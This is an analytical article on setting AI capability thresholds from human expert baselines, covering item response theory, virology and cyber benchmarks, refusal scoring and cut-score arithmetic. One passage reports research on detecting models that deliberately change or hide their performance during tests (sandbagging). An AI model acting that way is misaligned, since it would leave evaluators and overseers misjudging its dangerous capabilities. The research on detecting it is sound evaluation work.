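This happened because the benchmark difficulties are estimated almost entirely from AI models' scores. The data contain well over a hundred models and only a handful of human groups, so a benchmark counts as difficult if models do badly on it. Some benchmarks, such as those testing commonsense puzzles and simple visual physics, are easy for people but were hard for models. Average people had mostly taken these and done very well. On the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), three volunteers got everything right. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests, on which they made mistakes, and nobody had recorded expert scores on the commonsense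 benchmarks.

ARC-AGI shows how much a person's place on the scale depends on the test. Crowd workers scored 77% on average. On Epoch AI's published curve for the benchmark, that score alone implies an ability of about 151 on the ECI, slightly above GPT-5. The average human's 0.55 from the technical benchmarks would be about 100. The same kind of person is therefore either level with GPT-5 or about 50 points behind it, a gap equal to three and a half years of recent progress.

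To fix this, the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks (ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande), along with the models' scores on them. It kept mainly technical and scientific benchmarks, reasoning that people and models find roughly the same things difficult in those areas. The groups then ranked in the expected order.

This is reasonable if the aim is a scale of technical test performance. But the researchers already expected a particular order, and their choice of benchmarks helped produce it. It's not obvious why they removed TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but kept GeoBench, a visual game. Removing tasks that people find easy also removes much of the evidence that people are better than models at anything. A finding that models have passed domain experts therefore applies only to the remaining benchmarks. If a dangerous task also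 needs spatial reasoning or common sense, as laboratory work often does, a cut score from this reduced scale may be too low.

The researchers also tested whether missing data could explain the failure. They returned to the full set of benchmarks and filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that skilled generalists and experts would get 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved above the average human, whose estimated ability was still too high. The Policy Lab attributes the remaining error to the lack of average people's scores on hard benchmarks.

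That explanation is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. The invented scores assume that experts can do whatever average people can do, so they already include most of the ordering the test was meant to recover. A perfect score also pushes the estimated ability up sharply. More data would probably put the human groups in the right order, but a single number would still be unsuitable for comparing people with models if the two find different tasks hard.

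### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Several studies have compared the two orders of difficulty directly. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. The main set had 100 puzzles in five families: arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku, Minesweeper and placing rooks on a chessboard. People and models could solve nearly all of them, so the researchers measured difficulty by effort, using the median time people took to reach a correct answer and the median number of tokens (pieces of text) models generated while reasoning.

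Within each family of puzzles, people and models largely agreed on which puzzles were harder. Their correlations averaged between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as those between models. When Wang and colleagues pooled the five families, the correlations between people and models became negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, while those between models stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

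This reversal is a small example of the Policy Lab's problem. A scale built from AI results can rank people sensibly within one kind of task and badly across several, so an expert baseline is safer on a scale for a single domain than on a general index. The puzzles were small, though, and time and tokens are different measures of effort, so the exact correlations may not hold for success rates on dangerous tasks.

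Other studies found partial agreement between human and model performance. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the scores of people and language models across 19 combinations of task and language. *The Shared Word* (2026) used 200 Dutch word puzzles, each answered by three people. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. *The Shared Word* found no single explanation for this. If the puzzles had been a threshold test, human failures would have been a poor guide to what the model could not do.

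*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark of architectural drawings, also reports that people and a set of 25 models found different types of task hard. However, people averaged 35% on questions where guessing would give 25%. On matching floor plans with images, for example, people scored 35%, while the models averaged 59% and the best reached 96%. Because people scored close to guessing on every type of task, small differences in their scores between types are weak evidence of which types they find hard.

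Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues are more optimistic in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They argue that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty, and cite earlier work on addition and anagrams in which success fell along an S-curve as tasks got harder. This fits the puzzle results, because addition and anagrams are each a single kind of task. *METR's time horizon*, covered in a later section, relies on a similar idea, with human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

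Even when language models and humans rank questions in the same order of difficulty, they can differ on how difficult the questions are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use language models in place of human test takers when calibrating exam questions. The models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. On 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. An expert baseline needs the right difficulty level as well as the right order, because the cut score is a position on the scale rather than a rank.

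### The quality of human baselines

Model developers can rerun a benchmark on every model under the same conditions, but human scores come from separate studies, which the Policy Lab says differ widely in sample size, incentives, time limits and access to tools. The samples range from thousands of crowd workers to a handful of experts. The Policy Lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons with AI. According to Romero and colleagues, the review found problems such as small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

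Time limits affect what a baseline means. The Olympiad medallist got two problems wrong through arithmetic slips during an hour of calculation by hand, and might have caught the slips with a second hour. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, warns that the time allowed to people and the number of tokens allowed to models aren't directly comparable. Giving experts one hour and a model a very large token budget is a choice that affects the cut score, even if the evaluator doesn't report it.

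Qualifications are also an unreliable guide to test scores. *Soohak* gave 79 problems to five teams with different backgrounds. A team of mathematics students with Olympiad experience scored highest, ahead of a team of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science. Only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better than all five teams combined. The Policy Lab's scheme would count the researchers as domain experts, but it isn't clear where it would place the students. An "expert level" threshold on this test would have been higher if it were based on the students' score rather than the researchers'.

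*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, would make such choices visible. Under it, a report states how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It also describes the testing conditions, the resources people could use and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, the report explains why and gives another point of reference. Readers could then at least judge whether the 70% or the 81% group on GPQA Diamond was the right comparison for a given threshold.

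More radically, Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world population as the reference group. A task's level would be the negative logarithm of the share of people who could do it. With base 10, a task that 1% of people can do is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the scores of the groups that had taken each test.

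They checked the method by giving models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true TIMSS results was between about 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions worse. The tests behind the scale mostly cover school subjects and general reasoning, and provide little evidence about the skills that matter for a threshold on novel weapons, which only a few thousand people have.

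### The objection to "domain expert level"

One reader of the Policy Lab's post objected that its claims "clearly aren't true because the average human is still employable", as are generalists and experts. The reader thought the group names obscured a narrower and more obvious finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

The Policy Lab replied that it had limited the claim to technical and scientific benchmarks, and had warned that a model at domain expert level on a benchmark can't necessarily replace an expert at work. Benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of trial and error. But it defended the comparison because experts had taken these tests, though in limited time, and had done worse than the leading models.

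Both sides are right about the facts, and they disagree mostly about the label. The label matters a great deal for a capability threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. A cut score of 2.54 called "domain expert" appears to address a similar question, but it is based on two question-and-answer tests and an estimate. Calling it "the score of PhD-level scientists on GPQA Diamond and MMLU" would be clumsier but far less likely to mislead. The top two models on the ECI are both well past this level and still failed Hong's test on real work, which also supports the reader's scepticism.

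### Late-2026 models on the same scale

The leading models have advanced considerably since the study. The study's ability scores convert roughly to current ECI scores at about 24 ECI points per Rosetta unit, with GPT-5 at 2.81 on the Rosetta scale and 150 on the ECI.

| | Ability on the Policy Lab's scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | about 96 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | about 120 |
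| Domain expert | 2.54 | about 144 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | 150 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | about 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 3.8 | 174 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | about 191 |

Using GPT-5's original Rosetta score of 2.65 instead of 2.81 would raise the human positions by about four points. The ECI also includes benchmarks that the Policy Lab removed, such as ARC-AGI, so the two scales don't measure quite the same thing. Neither problem is large enough to change the order. Claude Fable 5.2 is about one Rosetta unit above GPT-5 and well above the committee of experts. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would reach the top performer in early 2028, within the Policy Lab's projected interval.

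In mathematics, progress has already overtaken that date. The Policy Lab wrote in March 2026 that elite individual performance was still out of reach. By September, Wang and colleagues were citing AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems were comparable to highly skilled human researchers. An evaluator using the top performer's 4.53 as the mathematics threshold would still have classed those systems as below it.

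## The Virology Capabilities Test: a biology threshold set by expert scores

OpenAI already uses the scores of human experts as thresholds in biology. One test it uses is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025. The test comes from SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. Enough results are public to turn an expert score into a rough cut score. That cut score depends heavily on which expert score the developer picks and how it counts questions that a model refuses to answer.

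### The questions and the experts

VCT has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. The questions focus on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous.

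Each question has four to ten statements, and a test taker gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and one in 1,000 with ten. Scores also understate how much a test taker knows. Someone who judges each statement correctly about 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets a six-statement question right only about 22% of the time. Raising that accuracy to 87% would roughly double the score.

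These two scores are close to the actual results. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in areas they had named as their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

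Specialists get nearly four in five questions wrong in their own field. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at matching this consensus. A model that scores above the expert average therefore agrees with a small panel of virologists more often than a typical virologist does. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and the test itself may be wrong on some of them.

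### From an expert score to a cut score

If one slope describes the whole test, then by the rule for examination pass marks, the average expert's score of 22.1% is 1.26/slope below the test's difficulty, and o3's score of 43.8% is 0.25/slope below it. o3 is therefore about 1.0/slope above the average expert.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, sets its threshold above the expert average, at 31%, which it treats as the 80th percentile. OpenAI rounded this from 30.8%, the score of the expert at the 78th percentile of the 36 experts. A threshold of "above 90% of experts" would be higher, probably near 42%, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the experts on matched questions, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94%.

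| Threshold | VCT score | Distance from the test's difficulty | Rough ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the average expert | 22.1% | −1.26/slope | 105 |
| OpenAI's 80th percentile | 31% | −0.80/slope | 125 |
| Above 90% of experts | about 42% | −0.32/slope | 145 |
| Half of all questions right | 50% | 0 | 159 |

The ECI column is a crude estimate based on two models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of about 130 and scored 33.6% on VCT. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 169 and scored 55.8%. The curve through these two points has a difficulty of 159 and a slope of 0.023 per ECI point, less than a third of WeirdML's. The thresholds "above the average expert" and "above 90% of experts" are therefore 40 ECI points apart, or almost three years of progress at the recent pace.

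The curve fits reasonably well in the middle of its range. It implies an ECI of 148 for o3, which is plausible for a model released a few months before GPT-5. It is probably wrong at lower ECIs. It predicts that the first GPT-4, with an ECI of 126, would have scored about 32% and easily beaten the average expert, but SecureBio names Gemini 1.5 Pro, released almost a year later, as the first model to beat the median expert. If SecureBio tested GPT-4 too, the cut score for the average expert must be well above 105, and the gap between the two thresholds is smaller than 40 points.

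High percentiles also depend on very few people. With 36 experts, beating 90% means beating at least 33 of them, and o3 beat 34.

### Experts who answered different questions

Because each virologist received questions from their own specialities, the raw scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two experts both score 25%, one on questions of difficulty 0 and the other on questions of difficulty 1, all with a slope of 1. Their abilities are −1.1 and −0.1. The second expert would score about 48% on the first one's questions, but averaging raw scores treats the two as equal.

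Luck adds to the problem. If each expert answered only ten questions, someone with a true success rate of 22% would have about a one in six chance of getting four or more right. In a group of 36 equally good experts, five or six would score at least 40% and count as an elite under a percentile threshold. The experts may have answered more questions than this, but short tests always spread scores out and raise the upper percentiles.

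SecureBio accounts for the unequal difficulty by comparing the model and the expert on the same questions. OpenAI's 31% comes from the experts' raw scores, and OpenAI applies it to a model's score on the full test. By SecureBio's method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33.6%, beat only 75% of experts, so the 80th percentile is somewhere between 33.6% and 37.6%. On the rough curve above, that is an ECI of 130 to 137 instead of 125. Part of this difference may be noise, since the model's score on a short set of questions is also partly luck.

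Item response theory is a better method. It could estimate each question's difficulty and slope from the models' results, since the models have all taken the full test. It could then estimate an expert's ability from which questions they got right, whichever questions they had received. Experts who answered few questions would get wide uncertainty intervals instead of misleadingly exact percentages. However, the difficulty estimates would come from models, which may find different questions hard than virologists do.

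This requires a record of which questions each test taker got right, and that record does not appear to be public. In a notice to question writers for a laboratory-methods evaluation, SecureBio said that the test "will not be open access", though it might grant access under conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes VCT as shared among major developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Published questions can end up in training data, so there is good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with only total scores and one slope for the whole test. SecureBio could calibrate the questions itself and publish their difficulties without the text.

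### Expert thresholds in 2026

Models have now outscored every human expert on VCT. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in April 2026, scoring 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model in June, and OpenAI reported 55.8% for Astra in September.

Any model that beats all the experts is at the 100th percentile, so the percentile can't show how far above them it is. An ability scale still can, and on that scale Astra is about 0.15/slope above GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring AI beyond all human experts among the field's most pressing problems.

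OpenAI uses VCT and three other question sets to decide whether a model has reached its "High" level, at which the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

| Test | Threshold | Astra, refusals as failures | Astra, refusals as successes | Distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% | +1.0 to +1.3/slope |
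| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% | −0.5 to −0.3/slope |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% | −0.8 to +0.8/slope |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% | +0.5 to +1.1/slope |

OpenAI judges that Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds and treats it as High as a precaution. Astra falls short on ProtocolQA, even though its score on VCT, which also tests whether a model can find out why an experiment failed, is above that of a model that beat every virologist. "Expert level" in laboratory troubleshooting therefore depends on the test and on who took it. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, the 80th percentile of 12 people depends mostly on the second- and third-best scores.

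Expert scores are less useful for OpenAI's "Critical" level, which covers models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI now uses four tests for this level, and it based the provisional thresholds for three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra was below all four thresholds.

Another developer, Reflection AI, drew a different conclusion from similar scores for Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of a revised VCT, compared with 21.1% for experts. The best open model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 open models scored at least 48%, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. After also considering other tests, Reflection AI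 nevertheless rated Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". A cut score lets developers compare models, but they can still disagree about what should happen when a model passes it.

The revised VCT also needs its own calibration. It has 279 questions instead of 322, but the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio added or changed some questions as well as removing others. A threshold of 31% on the old version may therefore correspond to a different percentage on the new one. Scores from models tested on both versions could be used to link them.

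### When a model refuses to answer

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some test questions look like dangerous requests. VCT's normal scoring gives a refusal no credit, the same as a wrong answer, so refusing lowers a model's estimated ability even if it knows the answer.

Counting refusals as failures can greatly lower a model's estimated ability. On the test about human pathogens, SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored above GPT-5.5's 64.7% on those it answered. If refusals counted as failures, Opus 4 would score below 10% and rank under the median expert. The gap between the two scores is at least 2.8/slope on the ability scale, nearly three times the distance between o3 and the average virologist.

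OpenAI reports a second score that counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound. A third option is to leave out refused questions. For Astra on the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI's two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Astra therefore scores 63% if refusals count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 86% if refused questions are left out. Only the first of these is below the 80% threshold.

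Leaving out refused questions can also bias the score, because they may be harder or easier than the rest. With calibrated questions, an evaluator could correct for this by using the difficulties of the questions the model answered. The correction would work only if, among equally difficult questions, the model were no more likely to refuse those it would have got wrong.

The cleanest solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI does for its Critical tests and SecureBio did for parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol assessment. A capability threshold should measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Safeguards do fail. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

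### Whether biology questions fit a general scale

Setting a biology threshold in ECI points assumes that biology scores rise with general ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, provides some evidence for this. It analyzes results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, using a statistical model that allows each test taker more than one ability. Ai2 found two main abilities, which it calls general reasoning and safety.

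One of the 16 was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 treated it as a safety benchmark and gave models higher scores for *not* choosing the right answer, so its correlation with general reasoning was negative (−0.89). Reversing the scoring makes the correlation +0.89, which means hazardous knowledge was about as strongly correlated with general reasoning as two ordinary reasoning benchmarks were: GPQA (0.81), which tests graduate-level science, and BBH (0.94).

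Before calculating a cut score, evaluators need to check whether higher scores mean more or less biology knowledge. If they mean less, a rule that applies safeguards to models scoring above 60% would pick out the least knowledgeable ones. Replacing each score with 100% minus that score fixes this, reversing the sign of the slope and leaving the difficulty unchanged. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) also gave higher scores for less knowledge on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, so a high "safety ability" there partly means not knowing biology. They also found that a few of these questions provide most of the information that separates models. A short biology test might therefore work well, but leaks of a few questions could invalidate it.

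BenchMIRT covers only models released up to March 2025. A strong correlation across weak and strong models can also hide differences between models of similar ability, and Reflection AI's results show such differences even within biology. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% to Beam's 48.5% on a molecular biology test, but 50.5% to Beam's 52% on the virology questions. A general scale can probably show when models as a group approach a biology threshold, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two similar models has crossed it. SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which applies the ECI's method to biology and would suit this decision better.

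Safety benchmarks as a group don't fit on a single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. A single ability explained only 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what the researchers call contextual harm.

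None of the eight benchmarks tests biology knowledge, so a virology cut score cannot be placed on any of these three scales. But the study does show why refusals are a serious problem for such a cut score. Models differ in how readily they refuse, and in Ai2's data WMDP scores did not correlate significantly with safety. A VCT score that counts refusals as failures therefore mixes biology knowledge with the tendency to refuse, and no choice of slope can separate them. Evaluators should estimate the two separately and apply the biology threshold only to knowledge.

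Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that deliberately change their behaviour during a test. They told models to be extra cautious on some questions, then searched for answer patterns that were unlikely given each model's overall ability. This caught at least 80% of cases where a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but only about a third where it did so on every question. A similar check might reveal a model that hides its biology knowledge, for example by failing easy questions while passing hard ones, but it would again require results for individual questions.

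### From test answers to laboratory work

OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps novices, while VCT measures how well the model answers by itself. To measure the help directly, Zhang and colleagues had people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including VCT, with access to several mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Overall, those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

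Laboratory results are much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants received no protocols for their tasks, which modeled the production of a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models came from the leading developers, whose systems already beat most virologists on VCT at the time, and their safety filters were off.

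The study suggests several reasons for the gap. Written questions don't test manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often proposed wrong sequences and materials for one task, and a novice may not notice such errors. VCT questions also start from a clear description of a failed experiment, which a beginner may not be able to write.

The trial leaves open whether AI helped, because only nine people finished the core sequence. The true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. The best models have gained more than 20 ECI points since that summer, so the result is a poor guide to today's systems.

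Trials like this could eventually provide cut scores too. Researchers would repeat the experiment with models of different abilities and find the ability at which novices succeed, say, twice as often as without AI. This cut score would measure how much a model helps novices instead of how much it knows. The trials would be expensive because so few beginners finish. Reliably detecting an increase from 6% to 12% takes about 350 people in each group, compared with 77 in the larger group of this trial. Counting intermediate steps would reduce the number of people needed, but the threshold would then depend on how far a novice has to get before the help becomes dangerous.

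## Epoch's Cyber ECI: cyber thresholds on a general and a specialised scale

Cybersecurity has enough public test results for researchers to build an ability scale for that domain alone. A developer can therefore express a cyber threshold on a general or a specialised scale, though the simplest method in use requires neither. The same model can be above the threshold on one scale and below it on the other.

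### Preset difficulty levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the security firm turns a model's test results into a single level. Irregular groups its tasks into difficulty levels, has the model attempt each task several times and plots the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls across the middle levels and ends near zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's level is the one at which the curve falls to that rate. A low rate suits dangerous capabilities because the model will rarely succeed at tasks above the resulting level.

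Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark shows what can go wrong. It has 226 challenges on real software and devices, in four levels. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two OpenAI models:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If a model's position is the point where its success rate crosses 10%, both models are between Hard and Elite, although Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. Linear interpolation between levels would put Astra about a third of a level above Sol, but nobody knows how much ability that represents. A 35% cutoff would give Astra three possible positions, because its success rate falls below 35% at Medium, rises above it at Hard and falls below it again at Elite.

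The method works only if success falls steadily from level to level. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, the strength of its defences and how much scrutiny its code has had. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, any single prediction can be wrong, so the firm compares the predictions with the models' results afterwards. For Sol, the first three labels carried almost no information. The method's advantage is that it needs only one model's results and produces a level that security experts can describe in words.

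### Difficulty estimated from results

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI estimates difficulty from the results of many models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) introduced the scale and examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber ability. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw.

One set of tasks came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI sorts its tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the size of each tier in the 70-task set that it uses for comparisons over time:

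| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Epoch entered each tier as a separate benchmark. This keeps AISI's grouping but orders the tiers based on the results. If the practitioner tasks proved harder for models than the expert ones, the practitioner tier would get the higher difficulty.

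The index has since grown to include 34 cyber benchmarks that are not part of the general ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch first fits these together with the general benchmarks, so models tested on both link the two sets. It then holds every difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber results alone. Finally, it rescales the abilities to the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model with a cyber score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

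The rescaling makes a model's two scores comparable, but it hides whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability over the long run. If cyber ability had risen twice as fast as mathematical ability, both indices would still show 20 points between the two anchor models. The Cyber ECI can still reveal a sudden jump in cyber ability, or a developer whose models do unusually well in the domain.

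In June, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on the index, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same on many cyber tests. Epoch AI found that this was because some of the tests were close to their ceilings and some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The models' scores differed more clearly on newer and harder benchmarks.

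### From the expert tier to a cut score

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 80% on AISI's expert tier. Converting this to a Cyber ECI score with the rule for examination pass marks requires the tier's difficulty and slope, which can be estimated roughly from two models with known abilities. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, which reports AISI's figures, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart give Cyber ECI scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 and 162 for GPT-5.5.

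The log-odds of the two pass rates, 0.10 and 0.91, differ by 0.82 over five points of ability, so the slope is about 0.16 per point. The difficulty is then just below GPT-5.4's ability, at 156. The same calculation works with the general ECI scores of 156.1 and 158.2 that Epoch AI listed for the two models in May 2026.

| Required success rate on the expert tier | Cut score on the Cyber ECI | Cut score on the general ECI |
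|---|---|---|
| 20% | 148 | 152 |
| 50% | 156 | 156 |
| 80% | 165 | 159 |
| 95% | 174 | 163 |

The two columns give different numbers for the same requirement because GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by five points on the cybersecurity scale but only two on the general scale. The same rise in pass rate therefore spans fewer points on the general scale, and a threshold of "165" means little unless the developer names the scale.

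The table illustrates the method, but its cut scores are imprecise because the published margins on the pass rates are 8 to 10 percentage points. If GPT-5.4's true rate were at the top of its range and GPT-5.5's at the bottom, both would be between 62% and 64%, and the curve would be so flat that no realistic model could reach 80%. If the errors went the other way, the 80% cut score would be 162, which GPT-5.5 already has. Epoch's full fit avoids much of this problem by using many more models, and Epoch publishes the benchmark results so that others can repeat the fit.

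The tier is also small. With eight tasks, solving one more raises the score by 12.5 percentage points. The pass rates above are consistent with a larger set of 21 tasks with five attempts each, where one task is worth about five points, but that is still a weak basis for a rule about safeguards.

A third model, Mythos Preview, has a Cyber ECI of 165. The curve predicts that it would pass 80% of the expert tasks, but monkfrom.earth reports 68.6%. That pass rate seems to belong to the early version of the model. The same comparison lists three completions in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six in ten for the newer version. Adding the model to the fit under its public name would therefore match the Cyber ECI of one version with the pass rate of another.

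### Tasks that no model can pass

The item response curve rises toward 100%, but the highest achievable score on some benchmarks is lower. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working exploits that let an attacker run code of their choice. Nobody screened the vulnerabilities to check that this was possible. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of them probably allow it, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score and divides every ExploitGym result by 0.65.

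This is the mirror image of the guessing floor on a multiple-choice test. With a cap, the rule for the cut score becomes

cut score = difficulty + ln(p / (cap − p)) / slope

Difficulty here is the ability at which a model passes half of the solvable tasks, or 32.5% of all tasks.

| Required share of all tasks | Share of solvable tasks | Distance of cut score from difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | −0.8/slope |
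| 40% | 62% | +0.5/slope |
| 60% | 92% | +2.5/slope |
| 70% | More than 100% | No such ability |

No model, however dangerous, could therefore reach a threshold of 70% on ExploitGym. The cap also affects a 40% threshold. An evaluator who put the raw 40% into the plain rule, with Epoch's difficulty and slope, would get a cut score 0.4/slope below the difficulty and apply safeguards too early.

Epoch reports that its results barely change with any cap of 50% or more, which is reassuring for the scores of models well below the cap. A cut score close to the cap is much more sensitive. If the required success rate is 60% and the difficulty and slope are held fixed, the cut score is 1.8/slope above the difficulty when the true cap is 70% and 2.5/slope above it when the cap is 65%. When the cap is 60%, no score meets the requirement. A developer would do better to set the threshold as a share of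 the tasks that experts have confirmed to be solvable, or to choose a rate well below the lowest plausible cap.

CyberGym, a set of 1,507 older vulnerabilities, has a milder version of the problem. Models must crash a program through one particular flaw, and Epoch found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify it. Epoch caps the benchmark at 95% but suspects the real ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the specified flaw counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time. A model that falls short of a 95% requirement may therefore have crashed some programs through a different flaw.

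ExploitBench gives partial credit, which can also make a threshold misleading. For each of 41 browser vulnerabilities, a model earns credit for up to 16 steps toward full control, so an average of 50% could come from complete success on half of them or from getting halfway on all of them. If only complete success is dangerous, the threshold's required rate should count only complete successes.

### Success in any of several attempts

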